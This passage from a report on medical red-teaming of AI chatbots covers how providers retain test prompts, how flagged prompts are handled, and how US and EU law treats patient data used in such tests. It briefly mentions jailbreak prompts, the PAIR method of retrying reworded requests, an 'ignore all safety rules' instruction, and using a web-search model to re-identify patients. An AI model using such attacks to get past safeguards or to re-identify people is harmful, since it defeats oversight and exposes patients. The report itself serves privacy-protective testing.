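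Such a link reveals who wrote the prompt. If a chatbot user asked about her own illness, the writer is the patient. If a doctor wrote the prompt during a red-team exercise, the link reveals the doctor, whose name may point to a hospital and a specialty. That could be enough to identify a patient with porphyria, since a hospital may have only one or two.

Testers can check for some of this before they send or publish a case. They could ask a nurse who has treated the clinic's patients, and is already allowed to read their files, whether the disguised version brings anyone to mind. If it does, the team should change more details or invent a patient instead. A model with web search could test whether a stranger could identify the patient, but its queries would send parts of the story to another company, so the team should first decide whether that is acceptable.

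## Who keeps the prompts, and for how long?

A head teacher can recognise Anna Berg in a test prompt only if a copy of the prompt still exists. How long the provider keeps its copy depends mainly on how the doctor accessed the model. The provider may keep a case typed into a personal chat account for years, but it usually keeps one sent through an API for about a month.

### Five routes to a model

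Consumer chat products normally keep a conversation until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days unless the company has legal or security reasons to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days, but if the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If the user later withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats in future training, which is more than OpenAI promises.

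An API lets a tester's software send prompts to a model. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and does not train on them unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it also deletes them within 30 days. But in *API and data retention*, it tells developers that it does not keep conversations by default, except those with its strongest models. Since these statements conflict, testers should assume their prompts will be kept for 30 days.

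Testers can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft does not pass their prompts to OpenAI. When Microsoft's software detects possible abuse, it may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Microsoft's documentation no longer gives a time limit for keeping prompts, but Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer that the company kept them for up to 30 days.

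Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing them. Organisations need the provider's approval to use it, and OpenAI has never offered it on consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports.

A business associate agreement is the contract HIPAA requires before an outside company handles PHI for a hospital or insurer. It does not require the provider to delete prompts immediately. Anthropic's service for these customers relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and Anthropic tells them they do not also need zero data retention. A hospital that wants no outside copy has to arrange that separately.

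Running a model on the tester's own machines is the only way to leave no copy of the prompts with a provider. This works for open models, automated graders and redaction tools, but not for tests of the chatbots that most patients use, because testers cannot download ChatGPT or Claude.

| Route | What the provider keeps | Who may read it | Can it train models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; at Anthropic, up to five years if the user allows training | Staff and contractors, for purposes such as improving models or investigating abuse | At OpenAI, yes unless the user opts out; at Anthropic, if the user allows it |
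| Standard API | Usually up to 30 days, but longer for some features | Mainly reviewers of flagged content | Only if the customer agrees |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or answers, with exceptions for some features and some flagged content | Normally nobody | Only if the customer agrees |
| Cloud service under a business associate agreement | Depends on the service and settings | Reviewers of flagged content, within the limits of the agreement | Only if the customer agrees |
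| Tester's own machines | Nothing | Nobody at the provider | Only if the tester trains one |

### Zero retention and the newest models

Red-teamers usually want to test the newest models, and zero data retention is hardest to get for those. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. These now include Claude Fable 5.2. A hospital with zero data retention can switch on storage for one workspace and leave the others unchanged. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

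Anthropic's reason for the 30-day store is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is an attacker who tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request, hoping that one gets through. The PAIR technique in the Mayo Clinic's method works in much the same way, so the store is meant to catch traffic that closely resembles a red-team exercise.

Many business customers objected to the storage, and both companies now offer or plan alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's systems. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but does not see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, announced in September 2026, which sends its alerts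 to the customer's own reviewers. Until that system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. A hospital should ask whether red-teaming counts as an internal business application.

These systems would suit hospital red-teaming fairly well, because a hospital can choose reviewers who already have a right to read the patient's file. But the systems still require a stored copy, so the hospital has to protect a growing archive of prompts that it might otherwise have deleted.

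### Flagged prompts

Testers write many red-team prompts to look like abuse, so abuse detectors are likely to flag some of them. A detector probably would not flag a plain question about sleeping pills and porphyria, but it might flag the same question inside a long instruction to ignore all safety rules. The flagged copy would include Anna Berg's age, job and diagnosis.

Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention or a business associate agreement. For consumer accounts, it may also keep the safety system's scores for up to seven years. The scores reveal much less than the text, but they show that the doctor's account produced something suspicious.

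OpenAI's terms are more protective of flagged text from customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI leaves their prompts out of its abuse logs. It can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must give written notice first. Once it has done so, its staff may read whatever the software flags. OpenAI can keep prompts from customers without zero data retention beyond 30 days when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, and it sets no upper limit.

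Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. It does this because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material. A hospital that tests a model on photographs of children's skin conditions should allow for the possibility that some will be flagged by mistake.

At Microsoft, authorised employees can read flagged prompts after a manager approves the request. For services running in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there. Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which stops the storage and human review but not the automated checks. If those checks detect severe or repeated abuse, which a long red-team exercise could well resemble, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

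Testers can avoid most of this by using invented patients in every prompt that tries to defeat a model's safeguards. Such attacks seldom need a real patient to work. Testers should also tell the provider about the exercise and get a written answer about what happens to flagged prompts, since notice does not by itself shorten the two-year retention period.

### Feedback, files, caches and connected tools

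A doctor who tests Claude in a personal account might click thumbs-down to record a failure. Anthropic then keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. If the doctor recorded the failure in the team's own log instead, Anthropic would not keep its copy any longer than it otherwise would.

Uploaded material can also outlast the prompts. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, and the data stored by its evaluation and batch-processing tools, until the customer deletes them. Testers use these tools to run hundreds of cases at once, so a single forgotten upload could contain data on every patient in the exercise. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, and keeps files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

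Zero data retention does not cover these features, but customers who have it can usually still use them without warning. Anthropic's HIPAA service is safer because it rejects most requests that use a feature outside the agreement. Neither arrangement covers the browser page where developers try out prompts, so if a doctor pastes Anna's case there to test the question before the exercise, the hospital's protections do not apply.

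Caches are a smaller concern. A provider can save some of the model's intermediate calculations on a long prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. OpenAI may keep these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, even under zero data retention. Anthropic holds them in memory for a limited time. An outsider would find it very hard to recover a patient's story from either, but a data agreement that forbids all storage may not make an exception for caches.

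When a developer sets a format for a model's answers, Anthropic also saves that format for up to 24 hours after its last use and does not protect it as PHI. A grader's format might list the permitted answers, such as "unsafe with porphyria". That phrase is harmless on its own, but the team should not put a patient's name or record number in the format.

Connected tools can send parts of a prompt to companies that have no agreement with the hospital. If the model looks something up through an outside service, that service's retention rules apply. OpenAI's business associate agreement does not cover live web search, and a website the model opens may record the request.

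### The New York Times order

Court orders can override the providers' deletion periods. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). On 13 May she ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted".

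The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API services with zero data retention. The company had already discarded the prompts sent to those API services and so had nothing to preserve, which is a good practical argument for zero data retention.

OpenAI called the order sweeping and invasive. Wang replied that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in* (2025). That is probably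 true of some users, but a doctor who has typed in a patient's story has an innocent reason to delete it.

The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the duty to save new data stopped on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had named.

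In October 2025, after the order had ended, OpenAI said that it still held user data from April to September of that year, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. If a doctor in Ohio deleted a chat about a patient in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept it for the lawsuit, though a doctor in Berlin who did the same was better protected.

The newspapers also asked to read conversations, at first 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million but later resisted handing over all of it. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's order for the full sample, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to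 Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI masked personal details and restricted copying and printing.

Red-team prompts could be in that sample. Participants at the Stanford event entered 376 prompts into each of two late-2023 versions of ChatGPT through its ordinary interface, which makes about 750 chats. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. If it drew the sample from 20 billion, it chose one chat in 1,000, and the expected number of Stanford chats in it is a little under one. This estimate assumes that the participants used consumer accounts and did not delete their chats.

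In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers have since alleged in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI "over-redacted" the 20 million logs they received, making them unusable, and that it had deleted or compressed billions of other conversations.

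### PhysioNet's rules for hospital records

PhysioNet, the website that distributes the MIMIC hospital records to approved researchers, has stricter rules than the providers do. Its agreement with researchers forbids them to share the records with third parties. PhysioNet's notice *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) explains that this rules out both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. It suggests Microsoft's Azure service with human review turned off, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Gemini through the Vertex AI cloud service, or Anthropic's Claude. According to PhysioNet, Gemini on Vertex AI does not train on prompts or answers, and Claude does not do so by default. The notice is dated April 2023, before Google announced Gemini, so PhysioNet must have edited it later.

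Researchers have to give Microsoft a reason for turning off human review, and PhysioNet supplies two. The first is that the data is sensitive and harmful outputs or misuse are unlikely. Red-teamers cannot honestly say this, because they are looking for harmful outputs. The second is that the researcher has no right to let Microsoft process the records for abuse detection, which is also true of red-teamers.

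PhysioNet tightened its advice in September 2025 in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*. Outside AI services must not retain MIMIC data, and PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must check that it does not store the text, train on it or let anyone review it. PhysioNet warns that even services advertised as zero-retention may not meet these requirements "due to internal processing, logging, or caching practices".

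The providers' terms support that warning. OpenAI's 24-hour cache is a minor form of storage, while Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged prompts is more serious. Claude through a standard API account appears to satisfy the older notice but would fail the newer one because Anthropic may store prompts for 30 days. PhysioNet does not say whether an encrypted cache breaks its rule. It also says it cannot verify what outside services do, so the responsibility falls on researchers, who usually cannot verify it either.

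Attack prompts make compliance harder still, because pasting a MIMIC note into a jailbreak can lead even a provider that normally stores nothing to keep the note and have someone read it. Red-teamers who need MIMIC notes should therefore run the model locally. If they have to test a commercial chatbot, they can invent notes in the same style, as the Stanford organisers did.

### The testers' own copies

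Providers publish deletion periods, but a test team often has none for its own copies, which can easily outnumber the provider's. Suppose an automated attack using one patient's case takes 20 attempts, and each attempt adds a log entry for the attacking model, the model under test and the grader. That case then produces 60 log entries, or 660 if the team repeats the attack on 11 models, the number Feier and colleagues tested.

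Some of these entries can last much longer than testers expect, depending on software settings. Microsoft offers a feature that saves prompts and answers so that customers can build evaluation sets from them. For organisations that use Anthropic's compliance tools, session transcripts from its programming assistant, Claude Code, are kept for six years by default. A tester who asks Claude Code to sort a folder of failed cases may create a six-year copy of text that the hospital meant to delete in a month.

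People also make copies by hand. A tester exports the log to a spreadsheet, emails it to two graders and saves a few striking examples in slides. The graders' laptops may back up their downloads automatically. If the graders work through a contractor's website, the company that hosts the site may have a copy too.

A team can prevent many extra copies by letting graders read cases in a browser without downloading them. It can also keep one list of every place a case goes, with a person responsible for each and a deletion date. The team has to start this list before the exercise begins, because nobody will remember every email six months later. Contracts should require vendors to delete the material, including backups, and to confirm the deletion.

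Published prompts are the hardest to withdraw. If a patient recognised herself in one of the Stanford prompts, the team would have to ask everyone who had downloaded it to delete it, and the team would not know who all of those people are. Releasing the prompts only to people who apply, as Bedi and colleagues do for some of their benchmarks, gives the publisher a list of people to contact. A team that publishes openly should include only invented cases, or real ones changed so much that the patient's own nurse would not recognise them.

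### Deleting a case without losing the finding

The strongest reason to keep a prompt is that someone may need to run it again. Small changes can alter a model's answer, as the NOHARM specialists found, so a developer may not be able to reproduce a failure from a summary. Someone harmed by the chatbot may also need proof that the developer knew about the fault, and if the team has deleted everything, the developer can deny the failure.

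However, a stored prompt does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the result, because models give different answers on different runs, and providers update and retire them. The team should therefore also record the model's exact version, the date, the settings and how often the failure occurred, none of which describes the patient.

Proving that a developer has fixed a fault takes many more runs than finding it. Suppose a chatbot recommended the dangerous sleeping pill in 20% of runs. After an update, it gives safe advice 14 times in a row. If nothing had changed, the chance of that would be:

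0.8^14 ≈ 0.04

The update therefore probably helped. But a chatbot that still fails in 5% of runs would pass all 14 runs about half the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. If they used the real case, they would send Anna Berg's story to the provider about 300 more times.

It makes more sense to replace the real case as soon as it has exposed a fault. The doctor can write several versions with an invented patient and run each one 20 or 30 times. If the model fails on them about as often as on the original, the team can use them for all later tests and delete the original. The new versions also test the repair better, because a developer could train the model to handle one prompt without correcting the underlying mistake.

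Sometimes only the original prompt triggers the failure. The hospital can then keep one copy on its own system, make one person responsible for it, and set a date to decide whether anyone still needs it. The report to the developer can describe the fault and include the closest invented version. If the developer insists on seeing the original, the hospital can run it while the developer watches instead of sending it in the report. The provider's servers would still receive the text, so the hospital would need an account with suitable retention terms.

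A hospital that expects a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve evidence, so it should ask its lawyers before it deletes a case. That duty does not require the hospital to keep extra copies on three graders' laptops.

### One prompt from December 2026

Suppose the doctor sends Anna Berg's case to Claude Fable 5.2 on 7 December 2026 through a standard API account. The prompt includes a jailbreak, and Anthropic's software flags it. An OpenAI model grades the answer the same day, also through a standard account. A colleague has uploaded the case to OpenAI in a test file, and a human grader has downloaded a spreadsheet. The team publishes its prompts in March without replacing the case.

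| Date | What happens to the copies |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The case is in the hospital's record system, the doctor's working document, the team's test log, the grader's spreadsheet, the uploaded test file, and the systems of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 8 December 2026 | Any cached calculations at OpenAI expire |
| 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's abuse log of the grading request normally expires; Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy by now too, but may keep it because of the flag |
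| 1 March 2027 | The team publishes the prompt, and other people begin to download it |
| 7 December 2028 | Anthropic's two-year limit for the flagged copy ends |
| No fixed date | The working document, test log, spreadsheet, uploaded file and any backups remain until someone deletes them; the team cannot recall the downloaded copies |

A court order could stop the remaining deletions at any point. If the prompt had used an invented patient, the deletion dates would be the same, but Anna Berg's story would be only in the hospital's record system.

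## Does the law treat red-teaming as research?

A provider's contract determines how long it may keep Anna Berg's case, but the doctor first needs a lawful way to send it, which can depend on whether the exercise counts as research. In the US, the research label mostly adds duties, such as review by an ethics committee, so a hospital has a reason to avoid it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the label mostly relaxes duties, because researchers may reuse old data for new purposes and keep it longer. A European AI company therefore has a reason to claim that its red-teaming is research.

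### One exercise in three settings

Suppose a doctor takes 30 cases from hospital files, including Anna's, and uses them to try to make a chatbot recommend a dangerous drug. The same prompts could be used in three settings. The hospital could run the exercise to check whether its staff can safely use the chatbot, and keep the results to itself. A university could run it as a workshop and publish a paper on how chatbots fail. An AI company could run it to find faults in a product before release.

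| Setting | Research under US rules? | How HIPAA lets a hospital patient's case be used | Research under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's quality check | Usually not | As part of the hospital's own operations, without the patient's permission | Probably not |
| University workshop | Usually, but cases that the organisers cannot readily trace may need no ethics review | With the patient's permission or a waiver, or after the hospital removes enough identifiers | Probably, if it has a plan, ethical standards and published results |
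| Company's product test | Perhaps, but the main research rules seldom reach private firms | With the patient's permission, or after de-identification | Probably not, unless independent researchers run it and share the results |

These answers are inferences from general rules. The closest official texts cover the validation of AI tools and studies of AI bias. Both activities resemble red-teaming, but the texts don't establish how a regulator would classify red-teaming itself.

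### When US research rules apply

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers systematic investigations designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the cases studied. The university is seeking such knowledge, but the hospital mostly is not. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule, has long advised that a plan to publish does not by itself turn a quality project into research. The hospital could therefore present its results at a conference without that making its project research.

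The company might argue that it is only checking a product. The closest official advice is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary. SACHRP accepts a similar argument about validating an algorithm if the developers will apply it only to the original dataset. If they intend it for a wider community or for data not yet collected, SACHRP compares it to a new diagnostic test and wants the same degree of oversight. A chatbot for millions of people is clearly in the second category. The hospital will also use the chatbot on future patients, but SACHRP was writing about people who build a tool, not people deciding whether to use one.

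Even so, the company will probably never need an ethics committee. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that in the US, only federally funded research and most research under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require ethics review, unless a sponsor or journal insists on it. A company that pays for its own red-teaming is usually outside the Common Rule, even if its work closely resembles the university's. But Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, and a company that tests a chatbot on patients as a medical device may come under the FDA's rules.

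### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule protects only "human subjects", meaning living people about whom an investigator obtains information through direct contact, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates.

Testers should not rely on the argument that a red-team exercise studies the chatbot and not Anna. SACHRP considered a version of this argument, about researchers who collect photographs of faces from websites without wanting to learn anything about the people in them. It concluded that the rule was never meant to depend on whether researchers want to learn about those people, and that asking this would burden reviewers for no good reason.

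De-identification matters much more. Private information is identifiable only if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. If the university's organisers receive a case they cannot trace to a person, the exercise may have no human subjects, and the ethics committee would then have nothing to review.

Whether the investigators can identify a patient can depend on the doctor's role. If she helps run the study, she is an investigator, and she knows who the porphyria patient is even when she types the case from memory. If she only takes part as a tester, the organisers may be unable to identify anyone. That might explain why the Stanford team's article mentions no ethics review.

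Human subjects must be living, so a test on the records of dead patients has none, but HIPAA still protects those records for 50 years after death. The testers can also be human subjects, for example if the university studies how clinicians judge a chatbot's answers when they are tired.

### SACHRP's doubts about de-identification

Investigators who start with identifiable records can often use an exemption. It lets them reuse existing records without consent if they write the information down in a form that does not readily identify anyone, do not contact the patients and do not try to re-identify them. SACHRP believes that this exemption and a related one for public information cover much AI research.

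A red team might break the last condition on purpose. If it gives redacted notes to a chatbot with web search and asks for the patients' names, it is trying to re-identify people and cannot use the exemption.

SACHRP is more worried about researchers who follow the rules. It calls much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. Researchers implicitly promise patients that nobody will connect the data with them, which is hard to guarantee when others can combine datasets. The patients also gave the information to get treatment, so they had no real choice about contributing to research. SACHRP urged the health secretary to re-examine what "identifiable" means, a review that the Common Rule requires at regular intervals and that SACHRP called overdue.

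SACHRP approved this advice in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Its doubts seem better founded now that models can search the web to identify the people behind a redacted text. But SACHRP did not call the exemptions wrong, and ending them might change less than expected, because it thought most AI studies under full oversight would still count as minimal risk and qualify for a quicker review and a waiver of consent.

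Its advice is not binding either. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) reports on a workshop about the practical difficulties of applying the Common Rule to AI, but the workshop did not change the rule.

### What HIPAA lets the hospital do

HIPAA covers the hospital no matter who pays for the test. It defines research much as the Common Rule does, but it has a separate category, "health care operations", for the ordinary business of running a hospital. Operations include assessing and improving quality, as long as generalizable knowledge is not the main aim. A hospital may use PHI for its own operations without asking the patient. Testing a chatbot that the hospital is seriously considering for its wards probably counts as operations, but it is much harder to make that case when a curious doctor attacks a chatbot the hospital has no plans to use.

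The hospital must also follow the minimum-necessary rule, which limits it to the information the task requires. The rule does not apply to treatment, so a doctor treating Anna may read her whole file, but it does apply to testing a chatbot, which is not treatment. The safety of a sleeping pill does not depend on Anna's town, her school or what she told the nurse, so the doctor must leave these out even if every contract is in place.

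The hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that receives, stores or processes PHI on its behalf. This applies even with zero data retention, because the provider still processes the text. The agreement also limits how the provider may use the prompts, so it cannot simply reuse Anna's case to test its next model. However, the agreement may let the provider de-identify the data, after which HIPAA no longer restricts it. A hospital that objects to this should check for such a clause before the first test.

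The university has different options. The hospital can give it PHI if the patient signs an authorization, or if an ethics committee or privacy board grants a waiver. The hospital can also share a "limited data set", which leaves out names, record numbers, street addresses and other direct identifiers but may include towns, ages and exact dates. To receive one, the university must sign a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients.

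Anna's case could therefore lawfully reach the university still including Harwick, her age and her admission dates, and her head teacher would easily recognise her. The university must also bind anyone it shares the data with to the same promises, which the standard terms of an AI account are unlikely to do. It does not need a business associate agreement merely to receive data for research, because under HIPAA it is not working on the hospital's behalf. A company the hospital hires to remove the identifiers first does need one.

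HIPAA usually does not apply when an AI company tests its product on its own users' chats. If Anna tells a consumer chatbot about her porphyria, the company is neither treating her nor working for her hospital. It is instead bound by its privacy policy, consumer protection law and, in some states, separate health privacy laws. In the US, a contractor on Project Lily could therefore read facts that a hospital would have to protect under HIPAA.

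### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to the hospital, the university and the company. Each needs a legal basis, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest. An organisation that relies on a legitimate interest has to weigh it against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives the fullest guidance on research in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The EDPB accepts scientific research as a legitimate interest, even when the research is commercial, and says that this interest can often carry significant weight.

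Using Anna's diagnosis requires both a legal basis and a second condition, which the GDPR sets for "special categories" of data such as health, sex life and religion. A divorce or a large debt is not on the list, even if exposing it would do great harm. The hospital may be able to rely on a provision for managing health services under a duty of secrecy, and the university may be able to rely on a national research law. If no law permits the research, the university can ask patients for explicit consent, according to the EDPB. A company testing a commercial product often has neither kind of law to rely on, so explicit consent may be its only realistic option.

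The hospital collected Anna's details to treat her, so each organisation also has to justify using them for a new purpose. The research label helps most here, because the EDPB presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. The university does not have to prove compatibility, though it must still check that the use is lawful. Other testers have to consider how close the two purposes are, how people came to share the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use might affect them and what safeguards exist. The hospital's safety check is close to Anna's treatment and would probably pass. The company's product test is much further from it, especially if she has never dealt with the company.

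An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. European regulators generally expect an assessment when at least two of nine warning signs are present, and these include sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. A test that sends patients' cases to a chatbot could easily have all three, even with only thirty cases.

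Researchers get this extra freedom only if they apply safeguards. They should use anonymous data if it is enough for the research, and pseudonymised data if not. They may use data that directly identifies someone only when this is strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, the EDPB may also expect independent oversight, a secure environment, confidentiality agreements or limits on further use. With safeguards in place, researchers can refuse a deletion request only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The university would find this hard to argue if Anna asked it to remove her case, since it could use an invented patient instead.

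### What the EU regulators count as research

The EDPB lists six signs of genuine scientific research:

- a methodical approach
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

A project with all six can be presumed to be research. If it lacks some of them, the people running it have to explain why it should still count.

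In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up works with a university to study bias in generative models. An independent ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the company may profit from the results. In another example, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing and does not share the findings, so the EDPB does not count this as research.

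The university workshop is much closer to the start-up. It may not need a hypothesis, because the EDPB accepts a stated objective for exploratory work. "Find out which medical questions make the chatbot unsafe" would probably be enough. The organisers may find it harder to show ethical oversight if they never asked anyone outside the team to look at the plan.

Project Lily is closer to the retailer. Its contractors follow OpenAI's instructions, do not choose the questions and have no findings of their own to publish. A company's red-team exercise could still count as research if qualified researchers chose the methods and were free to report embarrassing results. The EDPB allows limits on publication to protect trade secrets, so a company's right to redact confidential details from an outside assessor's report would not necessarily disqualify the exercise, though a right to suppress the report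 probably would.

The guidance may still change. The EDPB's consultation on the draft ran until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). The draft does not cover national research and health data laws, which can be stricter.

### Is a coded case still personal data?

A hospital might hope to avoid much of this by replacing Anna's name with "K-17" and keeping the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, shows how far that can work.

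The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. A lower court then partly sided with the SRB, and the EDPS appealed.

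The Court ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data. It may not be personal in the hands of a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the organisation that collected the data has a duty to inform people from the moment of collection, and whether the data is personal is judged from that organisation's point of view. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling applied a law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way.

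By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider that receives K-17's case may not be handling personal data, while the hospital that sent it certainly is. The hospital should therefore tell patients that AI companies may receive their data, even in coded form. The provider cannot rely much on lacking the key, because Anna's job, town and illness may identify her without it.

The Court also held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. The worry about her job that Anna expresses in a chat is therefore information about her, and the doctor's comment that an answer "could kill someone" is information about the doctor. A red-team log can contain personal data about the testers even if every patient in it is invented.

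### Testing for bias under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives developers a narrow permission to use special categories of data to look for bias. This permission originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted to require only that the data be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter wording "strictly necessary".

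The new Article 4a lets testers use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They must also restrict its reuse, secure it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the use must be strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

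This permission is of limited use to red-teamers. Anna's case tests drug safety, not bias. Testers can check for racial bias in pain relief with invented patients, so real records are not strictly necessary. The permission is more useful to a hospital that wants to compare a model's predictions with outcomes for real patients of different backgrounds. But the original rule barred other parties from accessing the data, and the 2026 regulation keeps its conditions, so a hospital could hardly rely on the permission to send records to an outside AI company.

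The same regulation mentions red-teaming by name only in connection with a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under one of its recitals, the ban should not stop legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law allows it. The recital does not settle whether red-teamers may use a patient's file.

### Tests in real-world conditions

The AI Act does not cover systems developed solely for scientific research, but this does not exempt anyone from data protection law (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The 2024 Act also excludes most testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

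A real-world test means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A doctor who types 30 old cases into a chatbot is probably not running such a test, because nobody will act on the answers. A clinic that lets patients use the chatbot before its release is probably running one.

For some high-risk systems, the 2024 Act lets developers run such tests if an authority approves their plan and the participants give informed consent. The tests can normally last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. Lawmakers have since postponed many of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

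Developers can also apply to test in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that an authority supervises. The Act allows them to reuse personal data there for certain projects in the public interest, including public health. The data must stay in a separate, protected environment, so a sandbox is better suited to models that testers can run themselves than to models they can reach only through an API. Lewis Silkin reports that national authorities have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one sandbox.

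### What the Digital Omnibus could still change

The July 2026 changes to the AI Act are half of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers have not finished the other half, which would amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which would have made it easier to treat coded cases as outside the law. National governments resisted. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the present definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. Final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own position.

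The Commission also wants an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems incidentally. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* note that the EU's data protection authorities have asked for its scope to be clearer. The exception might help a developer who finds a stray diagnosis in a huge dataset, but it would be hard to apply to a prompt that includes a diagnosis because the test depends on it.

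The most important part for red-teamers may be a proposed definition of scientific research. The Commission's version includes technological development and does not exclude commercial aims, but it does not mention AI. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes conflicting amendments in Parliament. Some would confirm that testing and validating AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others, from the far left and far right, would exclude AI development, training or optimisation.

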